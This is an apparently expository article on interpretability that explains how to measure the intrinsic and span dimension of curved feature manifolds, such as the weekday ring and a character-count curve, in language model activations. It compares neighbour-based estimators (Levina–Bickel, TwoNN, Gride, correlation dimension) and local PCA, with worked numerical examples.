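# Estimating the intrinsic dimension of feature manifolds in language model activations

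## Feature manifolds and the different meanings of their dimension

A feature manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that a neural network uses to represent the values of one concept. Language models turn each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and for some concepts, such as the days of the week or a person's age, those lists trace a smooth path as the value changes. The intrinsic dimension of the shape is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for a circle and two for the surface of a sphere. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, estimate this dimension to learn how many quantities a concept involves and how much capacity their tools should reserve for it. These two purposes require different numbers, although both are often called the dimension.

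### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. This vector, called the activation, is a point in a space with d axes. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in the activation and that is active on only a small share of tokens. Examples are that the token names a weekday or that the passage is computer code.

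In the simplest account, each feature has one direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction represents how strongly the feature is present. Word vectors offered early support, since the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of this hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. They count circles among the counterexamples to the strong form.

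The best-known circular feature represents the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the parts of a sparse autoencoder (explained below) and found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle in calendar order, and the months likewise. A single direction could not represent this cycle, because Monday and Sunday would lie at opposite ends. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also indicate that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward from a given day.

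The seven weekday names yield only seven clusters of points, so the parts of the ring between them are inferred. Engels and colleagues report that the rings reflect a continuous notion of time. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B gradually from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

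An activation carries many features at once. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but for far more that are nearly orthogonal. Because few features are active on any one token, the small overlaps between them cause little interference, and a model can store more features than it has dimensions. This scheme, in which overlapping sparse contributions add up, is called superposition. Engels and colleagues extended it from directions to subspaces, so that each feature has its own small subspace and unit vectors from two different subspaces have a dot product no larger than some small bound. They call a feature multi-dimensional only if no rotation can split it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split in this way, but the two coordinates of a ring cannot, because knowing one narrows the other to two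 values.

### The sparse autoencoder

A dictionary is a learned set of parts whose sparse sums reconstruct activations. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which every part is a single direction, or atom. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets most of the results to zero. This leaves one coefficient per atom, none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each atom dⱼ by its coefficient aⱼ and adds up the products:

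x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The atoms outnumber the dimensions of the activation, often many times over. Training adjusts both halves on a large sample of activations so as to minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …),

which is the form that Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second, with weight λ, makes it costly to use many atoms at once. Other versions enforce sparsity directly. Among those in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), JumpReLU autoencoders zero every coefficient below a threshold learned for that atom, while TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest.

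The decoder can only scale atoms and add them, so it cannot bend a single atom's direction into a curve. Two atoms at right angles in the plane of the weekday ring reach only a quarter of the ring, because their coefficients cannot be negative. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart reach all of it, and their combinations all stay in that plane. The number of atoms a dictionary needs therefore depends on the dimension of the plane, which is two, rather than on the ring's intrinsic dimension, which is one.

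### The additive mixture of manifolds

If some features are rings and others are plain directions, the older picture of an activation as a sum of directions needs widening. Bhalla and colleagues write

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the features i in S, with each mᵢ on its own manifold Mᵢ.

Here S is the small set of features active on the token, and mᵢ is the point on manifold Mᵢ for feature i's current value. For the token "Tuesday" in a weather report, x might be the sum of a point on the weekday ring, a contribution for meteorological text and several dozen others. When every Mᵢ is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the older picture, in which each feature is a single direction. Superposition occurs when the dimensions of the subspaces containing the manifolds add up to more than d.

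The proponents offer this as a working hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues say they do not claim that networks satisfy it; they want a concrete scenario in which they can define terms and prove results. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, adopt the formula for vision models and call it "a hypothesized model of representations". Bhalla and colleagues also acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

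Dalili and Mahdavi's version adds a noise term and describes each feature by its subspace alone. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) lets every concept contribute on every input and puts the rest of the text's content into one additional term. All these versions assume that contributions add without interacting, so the weekday ring must keep its shape and position whether the surrounding text is English or French, cheerful or grim. If a model bent or moved the ring with its context, an analyst would recover a blend of several shapes, and the dimension of that blend would be hard to interpret.

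### Intrinsic dimension and span dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The span dimension is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains the manifold. A flat circle centred at the origin has intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 2. If the circle bends out of its plane, one angle still locates every point, so the intrinsic dimension stays 1, but the span dimension rises to at least 3.

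Neuroscientists distinguished intrinsic from embedding dimension in recordings of brain activity before the distinction became common in work on language models. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe cells in mice that track the direction of the animal's head. The joint activity of these cells forms a ring, which has intrinsic dimension 1 but is so twisted that it extends through many more dimensions. They suggest that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information the cells carry and the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it.

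Papers use these terms inconsistently. Jazayeri and Ostojic write "embedding dimension" for the number of linear directions and "ambient dimension" for the size of the entire space, whereas Bhalla and colleagues use "ambient dimension" for the subspace around a single manifold. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) defines embedding dimension as the dimension of the smallest flat space that fully contains the manifold. Jazayeri and Ostojic instead count the directions that capture a chosen fraction of the variance, commonly 80 per cent. Noisy data make a cut-off like this necessary, so a measured span dimension always depends partly on the cut-off the analyst chooses.

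In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of a text with fixed line width. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The first six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve within them. The curve is one-dimensional, since the count alone locates a point on it, but it spans about six dimensions of the activation space. Changing the activations only within this six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke lines.

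The model stores the count along a curve, even though a linear probe, which is an ordinary regression from activation to count, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues explain that neighbouring counts must lie far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise. Placing 150 well-separated points on one ray would require enormous differences in vector length, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that ripples through a handful of dimensions avoids both problems. Modell found that Llama 2 7B also uses more dimensions than a variable has coordinates. He interpreted 5 different linearly readable functions of a work's release date, which is one coordinate, and 32 of a place's location in the United States, which is two.

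### Strength as a further coordinate

Features can vary in intensity. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that in a linear representation, contributions from different features should add, and changing a feature's intensity should scale its contribution. Neither condition requires features to be one-dimensional. Under the second condition, scaling extends each point of a manifold into a ray from the origin, and the whole manifold shrinks to the origin as the feature fades.

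Scaling a circle centred at the origin sweeps out a disc, while scaling a circle whose plane does not contain the origin sweeps out a cone with its tip at the origin. Both surfaces have intrinsic dimension 2, with one coordinate for the feature's value and one for its strength. Scaling does not change the span dimension, because a linear subspace that contains a point also contains every multiple of it.

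An off-centre circle gives a cone, which spans three dimensions rather than the disc's two because the displacement adds a direction. A constant vector in the decoder cannot account for this displacement, because the constant is present on every token and the feature on only a few. The weekday ring found by Engels and colleagues appears in the second and third principal components of its group, so some other direction carries more variance than either axis of the ring. A displaced ring with varying strength would produce that pattern, though other explanations are possible.

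The dimension that papers assign to a feature differs by one depending on whether they count its strength. Gurnee and colleagues leave strength out when they call the character-count curve a one-dimensional feature manifold, whereas a "one-dimensional feature" in the older sense is a ray whose only coordinate is its strength. In some networks, distance from the origin represents a feature's value instead of its strength. Lee and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that encode a token's position this way, in concentric shells.

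### A curve made of three harmonics

One example with exact numbers makes the difference easy to follow. Let an angle θ run once around the circle, with all angles equally likely, and let u₁ to u₆ be six perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. Define

m(θ) = √0.7 (cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂) + √0.2 (cos 2θ · u₃ + sin 2θ · u₄) + √0.1 (cos 3θ · u₅ + sin 3θ · u₆).

For each cycle of θ, the first pair of terms completes one cycle, the second two and the third three. These pairs are the harmonics, and they account for 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the variance, respectively. Each harmonic's variance divides equally between its cosine and sine directions, so the variances along the six vectors are 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05.

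The intrinsic dimension is 1, because θ alone fixes the point, and the first harmonic ensures that no two angles share a point. If the curve is multiplied by a varying strength a, the points a·m(θ) form a surface of intrinsic dimension 2. The span dimension is 6 in both cases, because no direction in the six-dimensional space is perpendicular to the whole curve. The variance along such a direction would be zero, but the smallest variance along any direction in that space is 0.05.

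The squared length of m(θ) is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, so the curve lies on a unit sphere centred at the origin. As θ advances, the point moves at a constant speed of √(0.7 + 4 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.1) = √2.4, about 1.55, so the curve's total length is 9.73, against 6.28 for a unit circle. The curve also bends more tightly, with a radius of curvature of about 0.69, against 1 for the circle. Consecutive months, which are 30 degrees apart in θ, are 0.77 apart in a straight line, against 0.52 on a unit circle. The higher harmonics therefore increase the separation between neighbours, as the ripples do in the character-count curve.

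The shares are invented, but the form has a basis in theory. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector. They assumed that how often two calendar words occur together depends only on the time between them, and proved that the word vectors then form a closed loop of cosine and sine pairs at whole-number frequencies. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between words, the variance of the nth harmonic is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets the rate of decline. With σ near 0.71, the first three harmonics would account for 71, 20 and 9 per cent of their combined variance. The proof covers only word embeddings, and the support for large language models is an observed match with the predicted shapes.

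The nearest measured counterpart is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Fel and colleagues analysed how it represents the orientation of curved lines and found that the first three harmonics account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The rest is spread over higher harmonics.

The seven average vectors for weekdays span at most six dimensions after their common mean is subtracted, which is just enough for three harmonics. The pattern also extends beyond loops. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) derives circles and saddle-shaped "Pringles" for cyclic concepts such as months, and uses harmonics on a sphere to explain how language models represent objects in the night sky. A sphere's surface has intrinsic dimension 2, but its first-degree harmonics span three dimensions, and its second-degree harmonics add five more.

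| Shape | Intrinsic dimension, fixed strength | Intrinsic dimension, varying strength | Span dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat circle centred at the origin | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat circle displaced out of its plane | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Three-harmonic curve | 1 | 2 | 6 |

### Which number a dictionary needs

A nonlinear decoder would need only two inputs for the three-harmonic curve, the angle and the strength, but a linear decoder needs six fixed directions to reproduce every point of it. This difference affects any dictionary that replaces single atoms with blocks, groups of atoms that switch on and off together, because the width of each block must be chosen. Fel and colleagues assume that each feature fits in a low-dimensional linear subspace and call this assumption "strictly stronger than low intrinsic dimension". Dalili and Mahdavi warn that the dimension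 of a feature's subspace may exceed that of its manifold.

Suppose an analyst measures an intrinsic dimension of 2 on the curve with varying strength and builds a block of width 2. The best such block captures the first harmonic, which is 70 per cent of the variance, and draws a perfect circle. Its output still identifies the angle, so the block may look like a complete success on a plot. But the distance between points 30 degrees apart at unit strength falls from 0.77 to 0.43, which leaves less margin against noise. Olah's note in Anthropic's updates warns against dismissing the remaining components as noise when the leading ones show a clean shape, because the rest may be what gives the manifold its correct distances.

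Most methods called intrinsic dimension estimation would lead the analyst to the narrow block. For example, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) applies the Two-NN estimator, which uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, to differences between paired activations. At that range a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the estimator should return a number near 1 however many dimensions the curve bends through. Counting principal components gives a higher number. On the three-harmonic curve, three components reach 80 per cent of the variance, four reach 90 and five reach 95, so the usual cut-offs come closer to the span dimension but still fall short of it.

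Papers can use the same term for different measures of dimension. Fel and colleagues, for example, report the "intrinsic dimensionality" of features in a vision model using a rank statistic, which counts linear directions. For the three-harmonic curve, a neighbour-based estimate of 1 and a rank near 6 could both be correct, but only the rank would show how many directions a linear decoder needs.

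## Estimators based on distances to nearest neighbours

A neighbour-based estimator can return 1 for a curve that spans six directions because it counts points rather than directions. If the data lie on a curve, doubling the radius r of a ball centred on a data point roughly doubles the number of other points inside it. On a surface, the number roughly quadruples. In general, it grows as r to the power d, where d now denotes the intrinsic dimension rather than the length of the activation vector. The Levina–Bickel estimator, TwoNN, Gride and the correlation dimension all measure this rate of growth. They differ in the size of the neighbourhoods they use and in how they combine the results from many points.

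### From counts to a dimension

Let f(x) be the density of the data at a point x, meaning the probability per unit of d-dimensional volume, and let V be the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 on a line and π in a plane. The probability that a new data point falls within a small distance r of x is then roughly P(r) = f(x)·V·rᵈ. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025), in *Manifold Dimension Estimation*, take logarithms of both sides:

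log P(r) = log(f(x)·V) + d log r.

If we divide by log r and let r shrink towards zero, the term with the density becomes negligible. What remains is the pointwise dimension of the data at x:

d(x) = lim log P(r) / log r, as r → 0.

On a smooth manifold with a smooth, non-zero density, this limit equals the ordinary dimension at every point. But the quotient converges too slowly to be directly useful. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the quotient is still 1.25 at r = 0.01, where the ball holds only 0.3 per cent of the data.

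Comparing two radii works much better, because the unknown density cancels. According to Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux, the method of *Manifold-Adaptive Dimension Estimation* compares the distances from x to its Kth and (K/2)th nearest neighbours. The larger radius contains twice as many neighbours, so the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller, raised to the power d, should equal 2. The estimate at x is therefore log 2 divided by the logarithm of that ratio.

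With a finite sample, the radius r cannot shrink to zero. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of any finite dataset. Intrinsic dimension is therefore a property of the distribution the data were drawn from, not of the data themselves, and estimating it requires assumptions about what lies between the sampled points. Neighbour-based methods assume that within each ball the density is nearly constant and the manifold is nearly flat.

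### The Levina–Bickel estimator

Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, asked which value of d makes the observed distances to a point's neighbours most probable. They treat the points around x as a Poisson process: points fall independently of one another, with the same average number ρ in every unit of volume. The expected number of neighbours within distance t is then ρVtᵈ. As t grows, new neighbours appear at the rate

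λ(t) = ρV·d·tᵈ⁻¹.

Suppose that n neighbours lie within radius R, at distances T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. The log-likelihood of a Poisson process is the sum of the log rates at the observed distances minus the total expected count:

log L = Σ log λ(Tⱼ) − ρVRᵈ.

It has two unknowns, the density and the dimension. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives ρVRᵈ = n, so the best density is the one whose expected count matches the observed count. Substituting this back and setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

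1/d̂ = (1/n) Σ log(R/Tⱼ).

The density cancels, so the estimate depends only on the relative distances. In a high-dimensional ball most of the volume lies near the edge, so most neighbours are at distances close to R, which makes the logarithms small and the estimate large.

In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours, k, and let R be the distance to the kth. Its own logarithm is then log 1 = 0, which leaves k − 1 terms:

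d̂ₖ(x) = (k − 1) / Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ), summed over j = 1 to k − 1.

This formula slightly overestimates the dimension. Under the Poisson model, each logarithm behaves like a draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the sum has mean (k − 1)/d. The expected value of the sum's reciprocal is d/(k − 2), which is larger than the reciprocal of its mean, d/(k − 1). The estimate is therefore too large on average by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), an excess of 12.5 per cent at k = 10 and 5.6 per cent at k = 20. Putting k − 2 in the numerator removes this bias. Levina and Bickel mention the correction but keep k − 1, since the two versions agree as k grows.

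With the correction, the variance of the estimate at a single point is d²/(k − 3). At k = 20 the standard deviation is about a quarter of d, which is too large for an estimate from one point to be reliable, so the analyst has to pool many points.

### How to average over points

Levina and Bickel take the ordinary mean of the local estimates over all points, and then average again over k from 10 to 20. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani objected in an online comment in 2005 that this does not follow from the likelihood. If all points share one dimension and the neighbourhoods are independent, the likelihoods multiply, and the value of d that maximises the product satisfies

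1/d̂ = (1/N) Σ 1/d̂ₖ(xᵢ), summed over the N points.

Local estimates should be combined by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. For two points with local estimates of 1 and 3, this MacKay–Ghahramani mean is 1.5, while the ordinary mean is 2. The two means approach each other at large k, where local estimates vary less. Binnie and colleagues report that the correction brings significant improvements at small k.

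At k = 2, the choice of mean determines whether the method works. Each local estimate is the reciprocal of a single exponential draw, which has an infinite expected value, so the ordinary mean does not converge however many points are used. Levina and Bickel's simulations on synthetic Gaussian data gave unreasonably high estimates for the first few values of k, as expected from the factor (k − 1)/(k − 2). Many papers call this estimator "the MLE", and a published estimate from it is hard to interpret without both k and the type of mean. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), which uses the corrected form on image datasets, notes that a larger k lowers the estimator's variance but raises its bias.

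### TwoNN

The assumptions of constant density and flatness are most likely to hold in the smallest neighbourhoods. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces an estimator, TwoNN, that uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. TwoNN depends on the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is always at least 1.

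The derivation starts from two volumes. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume v₁ = V·r₁ᵈ, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has volume v₂ = V·(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). In a Poisson process these volumes are independent, and both follow the same exponential distribution, with mean 1/ρ. The density cancels in their quotient, and the probability that v₂/v₁ exceeds a number t is 1/(1 + t). Since μᵈ = 1 + v₂/v₁, it follows that

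P(μ > m) = 1/mᵈ, for every m ≥ 1.

The ratio r₂/r₁ follows a Pareto law with exponent d. A shorter argument gives the same result. Given the second neighbour's position, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio exceeds m when the first neighbour lies within the smaller ball of radius r₂/m, which has probability 1/mᵈ because that ball contains this fraction of the volume. The second neighbour should therefore be more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a curve, a quarter on a surface, and one in 64 in six dimensions.

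The logarithm of μ then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, and maximum likelihood gives

d̂ = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N).

*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) replaces N with N − 1 in the numerator to remove a small upward bias. The formula is otherwise the Levina–Bickel estimator at k = 2 with the MacKay–Ghahramani mean.

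Facco and colleagues originally computed the estimate by fitting a line instead. They sorted the ratios, took i/N as the fraction F of ratios up to the ith, and plotted −log(1 − F) against log μ. The Pareto law predicts a straight line through the origin with slope d. They left the largest 10 per cent of ratios out of the fit because a few isolated points can tilt the line. On 2,500 synthetic points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the full fit gave 6.05 and the trimmed fit 22.16, while trimming hardly changed the results on two better-behaved synthetic sets. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a shortcut that evaluates the law at F = 0.5, which makes the estimate log 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio.

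Eight invented ratios show how the arithmetic goes:

| Ratio μ | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.48 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 3.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log μ | 0.049 | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.270 | 0.392 | 0.531 | 0.742 | 1.163 |

The logarithms add up to 3.44. Maximum likelihood gives 8/3.44 = 2.32, and the version with N − 1 gives 7/3.44 = 2.03. The median ratio is about 1.40, so the shortcut gives 2.08. The line fit without the largest ratio gives 2.69. All four methods are called TwoNN, but with so few points their estimates span more than half a dimension. The last ratio accounts for a third of the sum. If that point's second neighbour were half as far away, its ratio would be 1.60 and the maximum likelihood estimate would be 2.91.

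### What a feature seen 100 times can tell us

The TwoNN estimate has a standard deviation of about d/√N for N points, so its relative error is about 1/√N. For the eight ratios above, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 4.2, so the data could form a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional manifold.

With 100 recorded activations of a feature, the dimension estimate has a relative error of about 10 per cent, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 20 per cent either way. The estimate will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2 if the true dimension is 1, between 1.6 and 2.4 if it is 2, and between 4.8 and 7.2 if it is 6. One hundred activations are therefore enough to tell a curve from a surface, but not five dimensions from six. Keeping the ranges for d and d + 1 from overlapping requires at least 4(2d + 1)² activations, which is 36 for one dimension against two, 100 for two against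 three, and 484 for five against six.

These sample sizes are small by the standards of language model data. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 occurs 100 times in a million tokens and 10,000 times in 100 million, which would reduce the relative error to 1 per cent. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux also cite a result for data that lie exactly on a manifold of bounded curvature. The probability that the best possible estimator gives the wrong integer dimension falls exponentially as the sample grows.

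The square-root rule covers only the scatter from random sampling. It also assumes that activations are independent, so when text is repeated, N overstates the number of independent samples. When two activations are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so the analyst has to remove duplicates first. Noise and curvature add errors that may not shrink as N grows.

### Gride

With more data, a point's two nearest neighbours move closer, until the distances to them are mostly noise. TwoNN then estimates the dimension of the noise. To avoid this, Facco and colleagues ran TwoNN on random subsamples, where the nearest neighbours are further away, but this leaves most of the data unused.

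Gride, short for generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, keeps every point and uses more distant neighbours. Denti and colleagues choose two ranks n₁ < n₂ and take the ratio μ of the distance to neighbour n₂ to the distance to neighbour n₁. This ratio is a product of steps from each neighbour to the next. In a Poisson process the steps are independent, and the step from neighbour l to neighbour l + 1 follows a Pareto law with exponent l·d. The expected logarithm of the whole ratio is therefore

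(1/d) × (1/n₁ + 1/(n₁ + 1) + … + 1/(n₂ − 1)).

With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 this is 1/d, as in TwoNN. If n₂ is always twice n₁, the sum of fractions approaches log 2 as the ranks grow, so the typical ratio approaches 2 to the power 1/d: about 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.12 in six dimensions. This is the same doubling of the count that the ball argument started from, now with an exact probability law attached. The density of μ is

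f(μ) = d·(μᵈ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / (μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) · B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)),

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant here. No formula gives the best d directly, but the log-likelihood has a single peak, which a computer finds quickly.

Denti and colleagues compared TwoNN with Gride on 5,000 synthetic points along a noisy spiral in three-dimensional space, whose true dimension is 1. TwoNN gave 2.99 on all the points. On a random five of them, it gave 1.71, with an interval from 0.69 to 4.37. Gride, using distances to the 750th and 1,500th neighbours, gave 0.997, with an interval from 0.996 to 0.998. Gride's estimate is far better, but its interval excludes the true value. Neighbourhoods of 1,500 points out of 5,000 overlap heavily, so an interval that treats the 5,000 distance ratios as independent will overstate the precision.

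### Reading dimension against scale

Gride is most informative when its estimates are plotted as a curve across scales. The analyst runs it with n₁ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeps n₂ at twice n₁, and plots each estimate against the average distance to the neighbours used. This distance is the scale, meaning the size of the neighbourhood on which the estimate is based.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) plotted such a curve in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, an earlier version of the Gride paper. They used 50,000 synthetic points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 in one extra direction. When the neighbours were about 0.01 away, the estimate was 2.85, because the noise was as wide as the neighbourhood and counted as a third dimension. The estimate fell to 2.1 by a distance of 0.08 and then levelled off near 2. With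 noise in 20 extra directions, it was still 2.2 at a distance of 0.2. The experiment also supports the rule n₂ = 2n₁. When n₂ was 50 times n₁, the estimate did not fall to 2.1 until a distance of 0.18, because such a wide gap mixes small and large scales.

The plateau is the level stretch of the curve, where every doubling of the neighbour count multiplies the radius by the same factor, so the estimate does not depend on which scale the analyst picks. Facco and colleagues interpret the height of the plateau as the number of "soft" directions, in which the data vary by a significant amount. Their version of the curve plots the TwoNN estimate against the size of the subsample. For a set of 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the curve was flat at a dimension of 13.4 for subsamples of 300 to 500 images. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attribute to noise.

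To the left of a plateau, noise usually pushes the curve up. At the far right, the curve is no longer meaningful, because the neighbourhoods include most of the dataset. Denti and colleagues found that estimates for synthetic cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions fell towards 1 as n₂ approached the number of points. If the curve slopes along its whole length, the data have no single dimension over the available range of scales, and any single estimate depends on the scale the analyst chooses.

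A plateau may also reflect something other than the feature of interest. The weekday ring has seven clusters, and the nearest neighbours of an activation for "Tuesday" are other activations for "Tuesday". Even a clear plateau at small scales would therefore describe how the surrounding text moves activations within one cluster, rather than the shape of the ring. The ring can affect the estimate only once n₂ exceeds the number of Tuesdays in the sample, and even then it has only seven distinct positions.

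### The correlation dimension

The correlation dimension is an older estimator from chaos theory, where researchers used it to describe the sets of states that a dynamical system settles into. It pools all pairs of points from the start. Let C(r) be the fraction of pairs that lie closer together than r. C(r) is the average of the ball probability P(r) over the data, so it also grows as rᵈ when r is small, and the slope of log C(r) against log r estimates d. Binnie and colleagues explain that for a smooth density on a smooth manifold, the limit of this slope as r approaches zero equals the usual dimension. On less regular data, the limit depends on how the points are distributed as well as on the shape, because dense regions contribute more close pairs.

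The main weakness of the correlation dimension is that the estimate depends on the choice of radii. In Levina and Bickel's tests on synthetic spheres, this method had the smallest bias of three, but its standard deviation was at least ten times that of their own estimator. On 481 video frames of a rotating hand, the plot used to estimate the dimension had two straight parts. The range of distances they would normally have used gave a dimension of 19.7, and a range of larger distances gave 3.9.

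Levina and Bickel's own estimator gave 3.1 for the same frames, although the intrinsic dimension of a rotation through a single angle is 1. They acknowledge that the hand rotates along a one-dimensional path, but call the estimate reasonable because several basis images are needed to represent its poses. The number of basis images is relevant to the span dimension, not the intrinsic dimension. The excess over 1 more likely reflects noise, the spacing of the frames or movement other than the rotation.

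### Assumptions, settings and cost

All four methods require the density to be roughly constant, and the manifold roughly flat, out to the most distant neighbour they use. With 100 points scattered evenly along the three-harmonic curve, which has length 9.73, the second neighbour is on average 0.10 away, and the curve is almost straight over that distance. The twentieth neighbour is nearly 1 away along the curve, which is further than the radius of curvature, 0.69. The customary k = 20 would therefore violate the flatness assumption for a feature seen 100 times, but with 10,000 points the twentieth neighbour would be only 0.01 away.

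The methods also assume that the points are independent draws from one distribution. Tokens from the same document are not independent because they share context, and an activation's nearest neighbour may simply come from the same passage. A milder dependence arises when several points share neighbours. Removing the shared neighbours changes the TwoNN estimate little, according to the 2021 paper by Denti and colleagues. Shared neighbours are a bigger problem for the Levina–Bickel estimator at large k, which uses every distance up to the kth, than for Gride, which uses two.

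The formulas use only distances, so rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant does not change the estimate. The estimate can also exceed the dimension of the surrounding space, because the formulas do not take that dimension into account. For example, TwoNN returned 3.54 for a subsample of 50 points from the three-dimensional spiral.

| Method | Settings | Reach of the density and flatness assumptions | Main computing cost |
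|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel | k, often 10 to 20; type of mean | kth neighbour | Finding k neighbours of each point |
| TwoNN | Share of largest ratios to discard | Second neighbour | Finding two neighbours of each point |
| Gride | n₁ and n₂, usually n₂ = 2n₁ | Neighbour n₂ | Finding n₂ neighbours of each point, then a one-variable search for d |
| Correlation dimension | Range of radii for the slope | Largest radius | Distances between all N(N − 1)/2 pairs |

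Finding the neighbours takes most of the computing time. Comparing every pair takes time proportional to N² and to the length of the activation vector, but Facco and colleagues note that dedicated search algorithms find the first few neighbours in time that grows only slightly faster than N. A single search out to the largest n₂ also finds every distance needed for the other points on the Gride curve. On 50,000 small colour photographs, each a vector of 3,072 numbers, Denti and colleagues found that three competing estimators, which use angles or other geometric information, took between 1.4 and 21 times as long as Gride.

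## Estimators based on variance, angles and learned densities

Some estimators use the directions in which a point's neighbours lie, rather than only their distances. Local principal component analysis counts the directions in which the neighbours vary substantially, and angle-based estimators measure how close to perpendicular the directions to different neighbours are. A more recent approach trains a generative model on the data and measures how the model's density changes when the data become slightly noisier.

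### Local PCA

Gurnee and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to their entire character-count curve. Local PCA applies it to one small neighbourhood at a time. The analyst takes an activation and its k nearest neighbours, subtracts their mean and computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on, are the variances along perpendicular directions. The analyst counts the eigenvalues that are clearly above zero, repeats the procedure around every activation and averages the counts.

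In a small neighbourhood, the number of large covariance eigenvalues equals the intrinsic dimension. A smooth manifold of dimension d is nearly flat close to any of its points, so the neighbours spread out along d directions. In a neighbourhood of radius h, the variance along these directions is proportional to h², while the variance due to bending is proportional to h⁴ and becomes negligible by comparison as h shrinks. As the neighbourhood grows to include the whole manifold, bending adds more large eigenvalues, and their number approaches the span dimension.

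The three-harmonic curve shows both cases. An arc that extends a distance h to either side of a point has variance h²/3 along the curve and about 0.046h⁴ in the direction it bends. A common rule, which Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971, counts every eigenvalue above 5 per cent of the largest. This rule gives the arc dimension 1 until h reaches about 0.6, when the arc covers 12 per cent of the curve. For the whole curve, the smallest of the six eigenvalues (0.05) is 14 per cent of the largest (0.35), so the rule gives 6. If the feature's strength also varies, a small neighbourhood is a patch of a surface and the count is 2.

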